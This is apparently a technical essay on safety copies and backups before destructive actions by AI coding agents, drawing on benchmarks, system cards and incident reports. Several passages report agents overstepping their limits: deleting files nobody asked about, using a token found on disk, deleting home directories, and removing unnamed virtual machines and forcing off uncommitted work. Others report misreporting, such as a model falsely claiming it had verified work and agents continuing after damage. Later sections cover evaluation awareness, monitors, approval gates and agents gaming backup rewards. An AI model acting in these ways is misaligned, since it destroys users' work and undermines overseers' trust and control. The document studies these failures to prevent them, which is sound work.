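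An S3 lifecycle rule can delete old copies after a set number of days, so neither the agent nor the backup script needs permission to delete. The rule should go by age, because if it kept only the five latest versions, five bad uploads in a row would cause it to delete the last good one.

An agent with only upload permission can't download a copy to test it. S3 can compare a checksum during the upload and reject a damaged file, but a dump that passes this check may still fail to restore. A separate program with read access can run a test restore, as Grigorev's does every night, and report the result to the agent before the destructive operation.

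Create-only credentials protect a copy only if the agent can't get stronger ones. PocketOS's agent used a token it found on the disk, which no one had given it for the task. If an administrator's key for the backup bucket is in another project folder or a forgotten settings file, the restricted policy does little to protect the copy.

A separate cloud account reduces this risk, and Grigorev was considering one to keep development apart from production. A backup program in the second account can copy the production database into that account, for which the agent's computer has no credentials. The agent has to request a copy and wait for confirmation, which is slower than running `pg_dump` directly. The company also has to maintain another account and keep its keys off the machines where agents work.

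## Copies of passwords and personal data: the .env.old file

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were trash, `scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`, and two belonged to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, was an old settings file with the only record of a production database address and an API key. Three of the four agents deleted `.env.old`. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files when given a short version of the request.

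`.env.old` looks like a forgotten backup, and anyone who finds it may be able to log in to the production database. Deleting the file could lock the owner out. A safety copy would have preserved the credentials, but each copy also gives a thief another place to find them.

### How often agents overstep

The benchmark has 500 scenarios with harmless requests that an agent can complete without going beyond what the user authorised. Each scenario also contains traps, such as an opportunity to delete `.env.old`. The researchers kept a scenario only if a script imitating a cautious agent triggered fewer traps than one imitating an overeager agent. They then ran about 7,500 trials, recorded the agents' commands and file changes, and used fixed rules to decide whether an agent had triggered a trap.

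The table shows the share of runs with at least one trap, for the three models that the researchers tested in all four agents.

| Agent software | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

These rates may be somewhat too high. People who reviewed 50 runs agreed with 19 of the rules' 25 flags and found no cases that the rules had missed.

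Qu and colleagues switched off confirmation prompts, including those in OpenHands, so the table describes agents working with nobody to approve their commands. They still attribute OpenHands's low rates to its practice of asking before it continues. Differences in the agents' instructions and tools may explain part of the gap. OpenHands completed 74.8% of the tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, so unfinished work doesn't explain OpenHands's low rates.

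OpenHands did worse on cleanup tasks. In a repeat of the benchmark, it triggered a trap in 20% of them, compared with 8% for Claude Code and 36% for Gemini CLI. These figures are rough because there were only 25 cleanup scenarios and each agent ran a different mix of models.

Removing an explicit statement of what the user had authorised also raised Claude Code's rate with GLM-4.6, from 0% to 17.1% in 76 pairs of scenarios. The difference was only 2.6 percentage points in the full benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways.

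### How copies expose their contents

Agents sometimes copy secrets when they aren't making a backup. In one run, the user asked Claude Code to deploy a service to a test environment. The agent searched the shell history for the database password and wrote it into a new file, `.env.deploy`.

**File permissions.** On Linux, only the owner can read a file with mode 600. Copying it to a new file with `cp` does not loosen those permissions. But if an agent reads the file and writes the text to a new one, the new file gets the default permissions, often 644, which let other accounts on the machine read it. A database dump also gets the default permissions, so other accounts may be able to read its rows without a database login.

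The line `.env` in `.gitignore` matches only that exact name, so Git ignores `.env` but not `.env.old` or `.env.bak`. `git add --all` therefore stages the copy, and the next commit and push send it to the server. A dump called `before-migration.sql` in the project folder can reach the server the same way.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). It found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This doesn't show that Claude Code caused the difference, because its users may work on different kinds of projects, and people still decide what to push. The figures also don't separate backup files from other code. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions,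 in discussing GitGuardian's earlier counts, that detecting a credential does not prove that it worked.

Old credentials often still work. When GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% were still valid in January 2026. An agent should not assume from the name `.env.old` that the passwords inside have expired.

In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had exposed plaintext passwords, cloud keys and backups in a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA". No AI agent was reported to be involved. The contractor had switched off GitHub's default block on publishing secrets. One security expert suspected that the contractor was using the repository to sync files between a work laptop and a home computer. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

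MITRE's *CWE-530*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, covers backup files stored where unauthorised people can reach them. A typical case is a renamed source file in a folder that a web server publishes. The server runs `config.php` and sends visitors only the result, but it may send `config.php.bak` as plain text, including any passwords. Vumetric's *Exposure of Backup File to an Unauthorized Control Sphere* lists a 2025 case in which a WordPress backup plugin left its database backups publicly accessible.

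A cloud storage bucket has its own list of people and programs that can read it. If an agent uploads a customer table to a bucket open to the whole development team, even team members without a database login can read the customer records. Encryption by the storage service does not prevent this, because the service decrypts the file for anyone with permission to download it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores transcripts of its sessions as unencrypted text. If the agent reads a `.env` file or a command prints a password, the value goes into the transcript, where it stays for 30 days by default. The password can therefore remain on disk even after the user deletes the original file and the safety copy. The command `claude purge` deletes a project's transcripts but leaves the folders where the agent kept its temporary files.

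Secrets that a command prints also enter the model's context, a route that existing secret detectors don't cover, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026). An agent can avoid both problems by copying the file with `cp` and comparing the copies with `cmp -s`, since neither command prints the contents. To find out which settings the file holds, it can print only their names:

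`grep -oE '^[A-Z_][A-Z0-9_]*=' .env.old`

This would print `DATABASE_URL=` and `API_KEY=` for the file in the benchmark. The agent could then ask a specific question about the two credentials without seeing either value.

### Erasure requests and backups

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the data's purpose. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, for instance when the organisation no longer needs it. An organisation can refuse to erase data in some cases, such as when another law requires it to keep the records, but neither article exempts backups.

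The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) shows how unsettled the practice of deleting personal data from backups is. The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, collected answers from 764 organisations. Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about how organisations handle these deletions. Many organisations had no specific procedure and just waited for old backups to expire. The EDPB is considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

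The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because the organisation may need it intact after an attack. But the organisation should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. The same problem arises with safety copies. If an agent dumps a database at 12:00, the company erases a customer's data at 13:00 and someone restores the dump at 15:00, that data comes back. The company needs to keep a list of erasures outside the database so that it can repeat them after the restore.

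The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar approach. Its *Right to erasure* says that a valid request covers backups as well as live systems. An organisation that can't overwrite a backup immediately must put the data "beyond use" and tell the person clearly what will happen to it. IAPP's *ICO issues guidance on deleting personal data* (2012) lists the conditions the ICO set for putting data beyond use under an earlier law. The organisation could not use the data in any way that affected the person or give another organisation access to it. It also had to protect the data and delete it permanently once that became possible.

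This tolerance applies to backups that an organisation already has and can't easily edit. It is a weak reason to make a new copy of a customer's record just before erasing it. The agent can delete such a copy at any time, and the copy's only purpose is to reverse what the customer asked for. If the agent makes the copy without telling anyone, the company may tell the customer that the data is gone when it isn't.

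The agent may erase the wrong person's data, so there is still a reason to keep it recoverable for a while. One organisation in the EDPB's survey moves data due for deletion to a separate system that employees can't access, then permanently erases it a month later. This is a holding directory with restricted access. The EDPB calls it an interesting solution, but that doesn't mean a month's delay would be acceptable for every request.

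A database transaction lets the agent undo a deletion without making a lasting copy of the data. The agent can start a transaction, delete the customer's rows and check which rows have gone. If the result is wrong, `ROLLBACK` restores them, and if it is right, `COMMIT` makes the deletion final. The agent has to check the customer's identity as well as the number of rows, since deleting customer 4171 instead of 4711 also removes one row.

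For a larger change, the agent can make a safety copy that leaves out the person to be erased:

```sql
CREATE TABLE safety.orders AS
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id IS DISTINCT FROM 4711;
```

If the deletion also removes other customers' orders, this copy can restore them without bringing back those of customer 4711. It won't help if 4711 is the wrong number, so someone should confirm the number before the deletion. The copy also contains other people's personal data, so it needs its own expiry date.

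### A leaked key

A safety copy can also defeat the purpose of removing a leaked key. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a file containing a key from a project's entire git history. If the agent first saves the old history with `git bundle`, as the developer who nearly lost a project to `git filter-repo` recommends, the copy will still contain the key.

Deleting every copy would not make the key safe either, because someone may already have it. In the CISA case, the exposed cloud keys remained valid for 48 hours after the repository went offline. The owner therefore has to revoke the key at the service that issued it, replacing it first if a running program depends on it. Once the key no longer works, a bundle of the old history does little harm, and the agent can keep it until someone has checked the rewritten repository. Nobody can revoke leaked personal data, so in that case the agent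 should make a bundle only if the user agrees and sets a date for deleting it.

### Asking, encrypting and setting an expiry date

The agent in the cleanup scene could have left `.env.old` in place and asked about it. The file takes up almost no space, and nothing in the request required its removal. Leaving it doesn't make the credentials safer, but avoids creating another copy of them. Asking is less practical when an agent has hundreds of files to sort or works overnight. In those cases, it can finish the rest of the task and list its questions at the end.

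Encryption helps when a copy has to go somewhere that other people can read, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. With public-key encryption, the agent locks the copy with a public key, and only the user's private key can open it. This command uses the encryption tool `age`, and never writes the unencrypted dump to disk:

`pg_dump -Fc "$url" | age -r "$public_key" > before.dump.age`

The agent can't open the encrypted copy, so someone who steals the agent's credentials can't either. But the agent also can't test the copy, and nobody can restore it if the user loses the private key. Encrypted personal data isn't anonymous while somebody still has the key, so the copy still needs an expiry date.

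A short expiry reduces the time in which a copy can leak, but it may delete the copy before anyone discovers the accident. We can use the cost rule to compare these risks. Suppose a copy is worth $45 if the user keeps it until every accident has been discovered, exposure costs $1 a day, and people discover 80% of accidents within three days and 95% within two weeks. Keeping the copy for three days is then worth 0.80 × $45 − $3 = $33, compared with $28.75 for two weeks and at most $15 for 30 days. For ordinary files with almost no exposure cost, the longer periods would be better.

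People also disagree about how long to keep an agent's history. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of Claude Code logs, called their deletion after 30 days "nasty" and showed how to postpone it for 274 years. Such logs helped Wisp trace its database loss and another developer rebuild a lost project. But keeping logs longer also keeps any password the agent has printed.

The agent also has to report the copy's location, so that the user can restore from the copy or delete it. The report should contain the path but not the secret. Secrets often leak through notes written for agents. Radware's *The New .env* found hundreds of public GitHub projects with a live password or key in the instruction file that developers write for their coding agents.

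### A rule with a worked example

The rule below sets defaults based on what the agent is about to delete. The retention periods are judgement calls, and a company with its own retention policy should follow that instead.

| What the agent is about to delete | What it does first | When the copy expires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | Copies them and reports the location | After 30 days |
| Credentials that may still work | Asks; if the user wants them gone, copies them to a folder that only the user can open | After 7 days, or once someone has revoked them |
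| Personal data, during a migration or similar change | Makes an encrypted copy and reports it | When someone has checked the change, and after 7 days at most |
| Data that the user wants to eliminate, such as a leaked key or an erased customer | Makes no copy unless the user agrees to one | On the date the user has agreed to |

Suppose the agent asks about `.env.old`, and the user replies that it can go but isn't sure whether an old program still needs the API key. On Linux, the agent can run:

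```bash
set -euo pipefail
umask 077
store="$HOME/.safety-copies"
mkdir -p "$store"
dir=$(mktemp -d "$store/expires-$(date -d '+7 days' +%F).XXXXXX")
cp -- .env.old "$dir/"
cmp -s .env.old "$dir/.env.old"
rm -- .env.old
echo "$dir"
```

`umask 077` removes other accounts' access to everything the script creates. The copy is outside the project, so `git add` can't pick it up, and the folder's name contains the expiry date. The agent then reports:

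> I deleted `.env.old`, which contained `DATABASE_URL` and `API_KEY`. A copy that other users can't open is in `~/.safety-copies/expires-2026-12-12.k3Vq9T` until the end of 12 December. You can restore the file by copying it from there to the project folder, or remove the copy sooner by deleting that `expires-` folder.

The agent's session will probably have ended by 12 December, so a scheduled job has to delete the copy:

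```bash
today=$(date +%F)
for d in "$HOME"/.safety-copies/expires-????-??-??.*; do
  day=${d##*/expires-}
  if [[ -d $d && ${day%%.*} < $today ]]; then rm -r -- "$d"; fi
done
```

The job reads the date from the filename because a copy's modification date may not be the date the copy was made. `cp -a` and `cp -p` keep the original's modification date. If `.env.old` was last edited in 2024, a job that deletes files modified more than seven days ago would remove a fresh copy the first time it ran.

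The job also can't remove further copies of `.env.old`. If the computer backs up the home directory every night, the file stays in that backup after the folder expires. The user can exclude `.safety-copies` from the nightly backup, but will then lose the safety copy if the disk fails that week.

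## Training agents to protect user work: OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the deleted home directories

A user can tell an agent to copy data before deleting it, but the agent may not recognize that the instruction applies. Developers can also try to train models to make these copies. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for models to back up state before irreversible steps, but the company's published tests instead measure how well models leave the user's work alone.

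### Reverting only the agent's own changes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model on 23 April 2026, explains that cleanup is risky because an agent often has to revert or delete files in a workspace that the user or another agent is changing at the same time. OpenAI therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting simulated user work.

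Suppose an agent adds a function to `report.py` at 10:00, the user corrects a tax rate in the same file at 10:20, and the agent adds a second function at 10:40. The user then asks the agent to undo its work. Returning the file to the last git commit removes all three edits. Restoring a safety copy from 9:59 also loses the user's tax correction, because the copy predates it.

To do this properly, the agent needs a record of its own edits. If it copies the file immediately before and after each edit, it can undo the edit by using `patch -R` to reverse the difference between the two copies. The agent should also copy the file as it stands at 10:41, before reverting anything, because that version contains the tax correction.

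OpenAI's results for four models, where higher is better, were:

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Reverted its own work perfectly | Kept the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The avoidance score comes from a general test of whether the agent preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. The other two scores come from long, difficult runs in which the agent had to revert its own work. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the general test but almost always failed the difficult runs, so a good avoidance score is weak evidence that an agent can clean up safely in a shared workspace.

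Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, perfect reversion almost tripled, but the score for preserving user work rose by only 0.04. If a perfect reversion has to leave the user's work intact, as it presumably does, then GPT-5.4 often preserved that work but failed to remove all of its own, a problem GPT-5.5 mostly fixed. GPT-5.5 still lost user work in about 43% of these hard cases. Copying the workspace just before the revert could have made those losses recoverable, but OpenAI reports no score for making such a copy.

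### The GPT-5.6 scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers the flagship model, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It describes a test that places user changes and data where the agent is likely to overwrite them. One score measures only whether the agent avoids overwriting them, and the other also requires it to complete the task correctly.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
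|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of the same runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. Among the runs that left the user's data intact, Sol completed the task correctly in 53% and GPT-5.5 in 50%. The combined scores are equal because Sol's slightly higher completion rate in those runs offset its slightly more frequent overwriting.

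The combined score matters because an agent can avoid overwriting files by doing nothing. A test of safety copies would need a similar score, since an agent that copies a folder but never finishes the cleanup uses disk space without completing the task.

The scores in the two cards are not directly comparable. OpenAI had tested and released its earlier models with extra prompting that urged caution, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without that prompting. GPT-5.5 therefore had a cautionary prompt when it scored 0.90 in April, and Sol scored 0.83 without one. The July card also lists GPT-5.5, at 0.88, but OpenAI does not say whether it kept the prompt for that score. If it did, part of the gap between the two models comes from the prompt.

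Prompts can also make an agent less careful. OpenAI found that Sol was more likely to go beyond what the user wanted when the system prompt emphasised persistence.

### The deleted home directories

Thibault Sottiaux's account of the GPT-5.6 deletions covers a "handful of reports". Willison reproduced it a week after the card came out. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access mode, and Codex was running without a sandbox or auto-review. The model tried to redefine `HOME` and deleted the real home directory instead.

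A sandbox limits which files a command can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that in auto-review, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks any it judges unsafe. With both off, nothing prevented the model's mistake from affecting files on the disk.

`HOME` is the environment variable that holds the path of the user's home directory. Many programs look there for their settings, so developers often give a test a temporary home to keep it away from the real settings. Sottiaux's explanation does not include the commands, but two ordinary lines can produce the same result:

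```bash
HOME=/tmp/test-home npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The assignment on the first line applies only to `npm test`, so on the second line `$HOME` is the user's real home directory again. Setting the variable with `export` avoids this, but only within one shell. If the agent software starts a new shell for each tool call, a cleanup command in the next call will still use the real home directory.

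An agent that makes this mistake intends to delete a folder of test files that it created a minute earlier. Under the cost rule, the loss *L* from deleting such a folder is almost zero, so even a well-trained agent would conclude that a copy isn't worth making. Training the model to value user work more highly does not help if it believes no user work is involved.

A separate variable for the temporary folder removes the ambiguity:

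```bash
scratch=$(mktemp -d)
HOME="$scratch" npm test
rm -rf -- "$scratch"
```

If `scratch` has no value in a new shell, the last line receives an empty path and deletes nothing. The agent should not add `/*` after the variable, because if the variable were empty, the command would try to delete everything in the root directory.

A sandbox would have limited the damage but might not have prevented it. If the agent could write only to the project and a temporary folder, `rm -rf "$HOME"` would fail on most of the home directory. But projects are usually stored inside the home directory, so the command could still delete the current project. Auto-review has a better chance of stopping the command, because the second model may not repeat the first model's mistake about where `$HOME` points.

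The test that deleted Sebastien Guillemot's 700 GB data folder seems to have gone wrong in a similar way. The model was testing the safeguards that should have kept a script for clearing temporary folders from deleting anything else. If the model expected the safeguards to work, it had no reason to copy the data folder first. In both cases, the copy would have had to come from outside the agent, such as from an automatic snapshot.

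### Virtual machines that the user had not named

The GPT-5.6 card describes a different kind of mistake, from OpenAI's internal use. A user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the published summary. Sol could not find those names in one part of the system, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed their active processes and force-removed git worktrees. Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

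A habit of making safety copies could have helped here. Sol recognized that it was deleting machines whose names did not match the user's list. Git normally won't remove a worktree with uncommitted changes unless the command includes `--force`, so forcing the removal bypassed a check that protects such work. Saving the changes first would probably have taken seconds. Asking the user about the names would have been better, since a copy of the files cannot restart the processes that Sol killed.

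OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to a permissive reading of instructions that treats anything the user has not clearly prohibited as allowed. To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue earlier internal coding sessions from their records and used a monitor to rate the results. Sol reached severity level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates were low. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

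OpenAI also tested whether a monitor could detect destructive handling of a user's changes from the model's written reasoning alone. Detection was easier with Sol than with GPT-5.5 because Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. Agent software could use such a description as a signal to make a copy, though the signal would be less reliable if the model described the target as a temporary folder.

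### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reports two tests of destructive behaviour that the company built for this model. Its main new concern was that the model might act recklessly to reach a goal the user had set.

In the first test, the model takes over partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects. Time is short and no human is available for guidance. The model passes if it investigates the problem and tries prudent solutions without doing anything destructive or highly risky. It can fail by taking a destructive action or by giving up before looking properly for a safe alternative. Anthropic calls this second failure "ineffective".

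Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, gives total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Counting both kinds of failure prevents a model from scoring well by refusing every difficult task.

Another model wrote the output of each command, so no real system was at risk. This makes a production emergency easy to simulate, but the test cannot show whether a safety copy would work. If the agent ran `pg_dump` and then `pg_restore`, the simulating model could generate success messages for both, even though neither a database nor a dump existed.

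For the second test, Anthropic searched transcripts of real internal Claude Code sessions for cases in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had behaved destructively, for example by deleting files, forcing git operations or killing jobs without explicit permission. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action, had each model produce one new action from that point, and used a third model to judge whether that action was destructive.

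Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but how much less depended heavily on which model's transcripts Anthropic used. Every transcript had originally led to a destructive action, yet both models were destructive less than half the time when rerun from the same moment. One good run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave the same way next time.

Because this test samples only one action, it could misjudge an agent that makes safety copies. An agent that copies a folder in one call and deletes the original in the next would pass, since the test ends after the copy. If the agent put both commands in a single call, the judge might mark that call as destructive. A fair test would have to continue until the agent finished the cleanup, then check what the user could recover.

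Anthropic also compared destructive behaviour with honesty in a wider set of simulated conversations and found no cases in which the final Mythos Preview took a seriously destructive action without fully disclosing it. Disclosure helps even without a safety copy, because a user who learns of a deletion immediately can stop writing to the disk and look for other backups.

### Results for newer models

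OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions were complicated, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often each model took a destructive action, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
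|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With the confirmation policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In these tasks, the policy helped the older models as much as the newer training helped Astra. The policy costs far less than training a model, but it works only if the agent recognises that an action needs confirmation. An agent that thinks it is clearing a temporary folder may not ask. A result of zero also doesn't rule out failures, since the true rate could be about 0.6% after 500 tasks without one.

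OpenAI repeated its simulation of internal coding work on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). These flags cover leaked data and disabled security controls as well as deletions. At the same rates, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would see about six flags with Astra and 13 with Sol each day. OpenAI warns that outside use may differ from its own.

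Anthropic's results since Mythos Preview are less encouraging. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve users' goals. The company's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them, so it could in principle have made a copy first or stopped.

Many of the losses in earlier sections involved no such recognition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Four days later, Opus 5 erased a developer's production database. Both can be true because a well-aligned model can still use the wrong address.

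None of these evaluations measures whether an agent makes a usable safety copy. OpenAI's test counts overwritten user work, so an agent that saved the user's version elsewhere before overwriting it would presumably still fail. Waghmare and Sufi's restore tests covered the software that saves copies, not whether an agent decides to make one.

### A gate that gives no credit for backups

Some agent software checks each action against written rules before running it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 "decision models" for this job, along with two ordinary language models. A decision model reads a proposed action and a list of questions, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Beno works on Agent Approve, a product that uses such models to allow an action, block it or ask the user.

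The test used 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 28 rules. One rule covers permanent deletion, and its recommended setting is to block. Beno had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 separately write examples and counterexamples for each rule. GPT-6's version of the deletion rule includes the clause "an earlier backup does not change the deletion", which is missing from the Opus version that Beno used for the main results. Both versions exempt moves to a recoverable trash folder.

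There is a good case for GPT-6's clause. In Beno's main tests, the model receives one tool call at a time, so it can't check whether an earlier backup exists, what it contains or where it is stored. The agent might write "already backed up" in the command's description, but it could be mistaken or following hidden instructions from a web page. If that claim were enough to excuse a deletion, an agent could get any deletion excused by making it. Even a backup that exists may not survive the deletion, as PocketOS found.

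The case against the clause is that it discourages the agent from making copies. If the gate blocks a deletion with or without a copy, making one takes time and gains the agent nothing. The user who has to approve the deletion also gets the same warning either way. The exemption for trash folders is inconsistent, because the gate lets the agent move a dataset to the trash on the same disk but blocks it from deleting the dataset after copying it to another disk and checking the copy, even though the second method also protects against disk failure.

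The two positions are compatible if the software classifies an action separately from deciding whether to allow it. Beno's design already does this, since the model estimates whether the action is a permanent deletion and ordinary code decides how to respond. The agent software could make and check the copy itself, then record the path, the hashes and the storage location. When the agent tries to delete the source, the code could check that it still matches the hashes and, if so, change "block" to "ask" or "allow". The evidence would then come from the software's own record, so the agent's description of the command would not matter.

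The Opus version of the rule is also useful for cases like the deleted home directories because it counts any `rm` command as a permanent deletion, even if the target is in a temporary folder and a comment describes it as safe. A gate with this rule should flag `rm -rf "$HOME"` whatever the agent assumes about the variable. Like AcaClaw's filter, it could still miss a deletion inside a script.

The examples and counterexamples made the gate more accurate. With Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for the product, the gate detected 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and unnecessarily interrupted 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Jev typically answered in 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests.

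But 4.8% probably understates how often a user would find an interruption pointless. Under the rule, deleting a real temporary folder is a permanent deletion, so stopping it counts as a correct detection. Coding agents delete temporary folders all the time. If a gate stops each deletion, users may start approving every request without reading it, or turn the gate off. If the software instead made a copy when it flagged a deletion, the user would not have to do anything.

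### What a reward for copying would have to check

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt. The simplest way to encourage safety copies would be to award a point whenever the agent makes one before deleting something. An agent could earn that point by creating an empty file called `backup.sql`, copying worthless files, or creating files just to copy and delete them.

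A better reward would test whether the copy works:

1. Before the run, the training program records the hashes of all the files and marks the ones that the simulated user wants to keep.
2. The agent does the task, including the cleanup, and writes its final report.
3. The program simulates an accident by deleting the whole project folder, or by sending a deletion request with the agent's own credentials.
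4. A fresh session, which has only the final report, follows the agent's instructions and restores the copy to a scratch location.
5. The program compares the result with the recorded hashes and subtracts points for disk space, time and any secrets that other accounts can read in the copy.

The third step catches copies stored inside the project or within reach of the same credentials. The trial restore in the fourth step catches empty dumps, missing files, and reports that omit the copy's location. It also makes the score independent of the agent's claims. In one of OpenAI's examples, Sol changed a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. Such an agent can also report a backup it never made or tested.

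The program should also vary the accident. If it always deletes the project folder, the agent may learn to put every copy in `/tmp`, which is safe from that deletion but may be cleared by a restart. If the simulated user edits a file after the agent has copied it, the restore instructions should preserve that edit.

Even a reward that checks everything can lead an agent to make needless copies if accidents are too common in training. Suppose the reward subtracts the value of any data the user can't recover and a penalty for the copy. The expected gain from copying is then p × q × L − c − e, as in the cost rule. At a realistic *p* of 0.001, the agent would see one accident in a thousand runs, which gives it little to learn from. The developers might therefore stage accidents in 20% of the runs.

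This makes every copy look 200 times as valuable as it is. For a build folder that the agent can regenerate for $5, a copy with *q* = 0.9 is actually worth $0.0045 but would be worth $0.90 in training. If the copy costs $0.10, the agent learns to make it every time. An agent that rebuilds a 500 MB folder 40 times a day would leave 20 GB of useless copies daily. The developers can correct this by multiplying the loss in each accident by 0.001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.005, which returns the copy's value to $0.0045.

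Copies can also make an agent more willing to delete. If the reward removes the whole penalty for a deletion once a copy exists, the agent has no reason to ask before deleting something the user never mentioned. The user then has to discover the deletion and restore the data. The reward should keep a smaller penalty for an unauthorised deletion even if the copy restores perfectly.

None of this helps with the deleted home directories unless the training includes mistaken beliefs. In some runs, the program could reset a variable between two tool calls, put a link to live data inside a folder of test files, or enter a production address in a test setting. An agent can't learn to copy data that it doesn't know it is deleting, but it can learn to check what a path contains before deciding that no copy is necessary. Before removing what it believes is a temporary folder, it could run:

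```bash
printf '%s\n' "$HOME"
find "$HOME" -maxdepth 1 | head -n 20
```

If the agent expects `/tmp/test-home` and the first line of output is `/Users/anna`, it has found the mistake before deleting anything. The check takes a fraction of a second, so the agent can run it before every recursive deletion, including the many where making a copy would be wasteful.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. An agent could therefore learn to make careful copies in training and skip them in ordinary work. To check for this, a developer could, with users' permission, sample real sessions in which an agent deleted something and try to restore the data from any copies the agent left.

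## Snapshots taken automatically: YoloFS, Planarian and Claude Code

When an agent fails to identify an operation as dangerous, as when GPT-5.6 deleted users' home directories, the agent software or the file system can still make a safety copy.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes it a design principle that the system saves enough state to roll back any destructive or irreversible action before running it. The model can only propose actions, and a separate engine checks and runs them. When the engine classes an action as destructive, such as overwriting or deleting a file, changing a configuration or writing to a database, it first saves the affected resource.

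The engine, rather than the agent, now has to recognise dangerous commands. It can easily classify `rm`, but may miss `prisma migrate diff` or a deletion inside a script. It also has to work out which files a command will affect before it can save them. Taking a snapshot of everything after every command avoids both problems. Each snapshot records the state just before the next command, so there is no need to predict what that command will do.

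### A study of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

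Among the cases of harm or attack, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. A routine that makes copies only before deletions would miss the overwrites, the largest group. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a git copy of the project doesn't help. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

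In reports that showed whether the data was recoverable, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These shares probably overstate how bad a typical mistake is, because people are more likely to report serious losses.

The causes explain why Zhong and colleagues decided to monitor files instead of commands. In 77 reports, the agent used a shell command to get around rules that covered only the agent software's own file tools. In 52, a filter misjudged a command because it checked the command's text and not its effect. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell expanded the character to the path of the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that directory.

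### How YoloFS holds back changes

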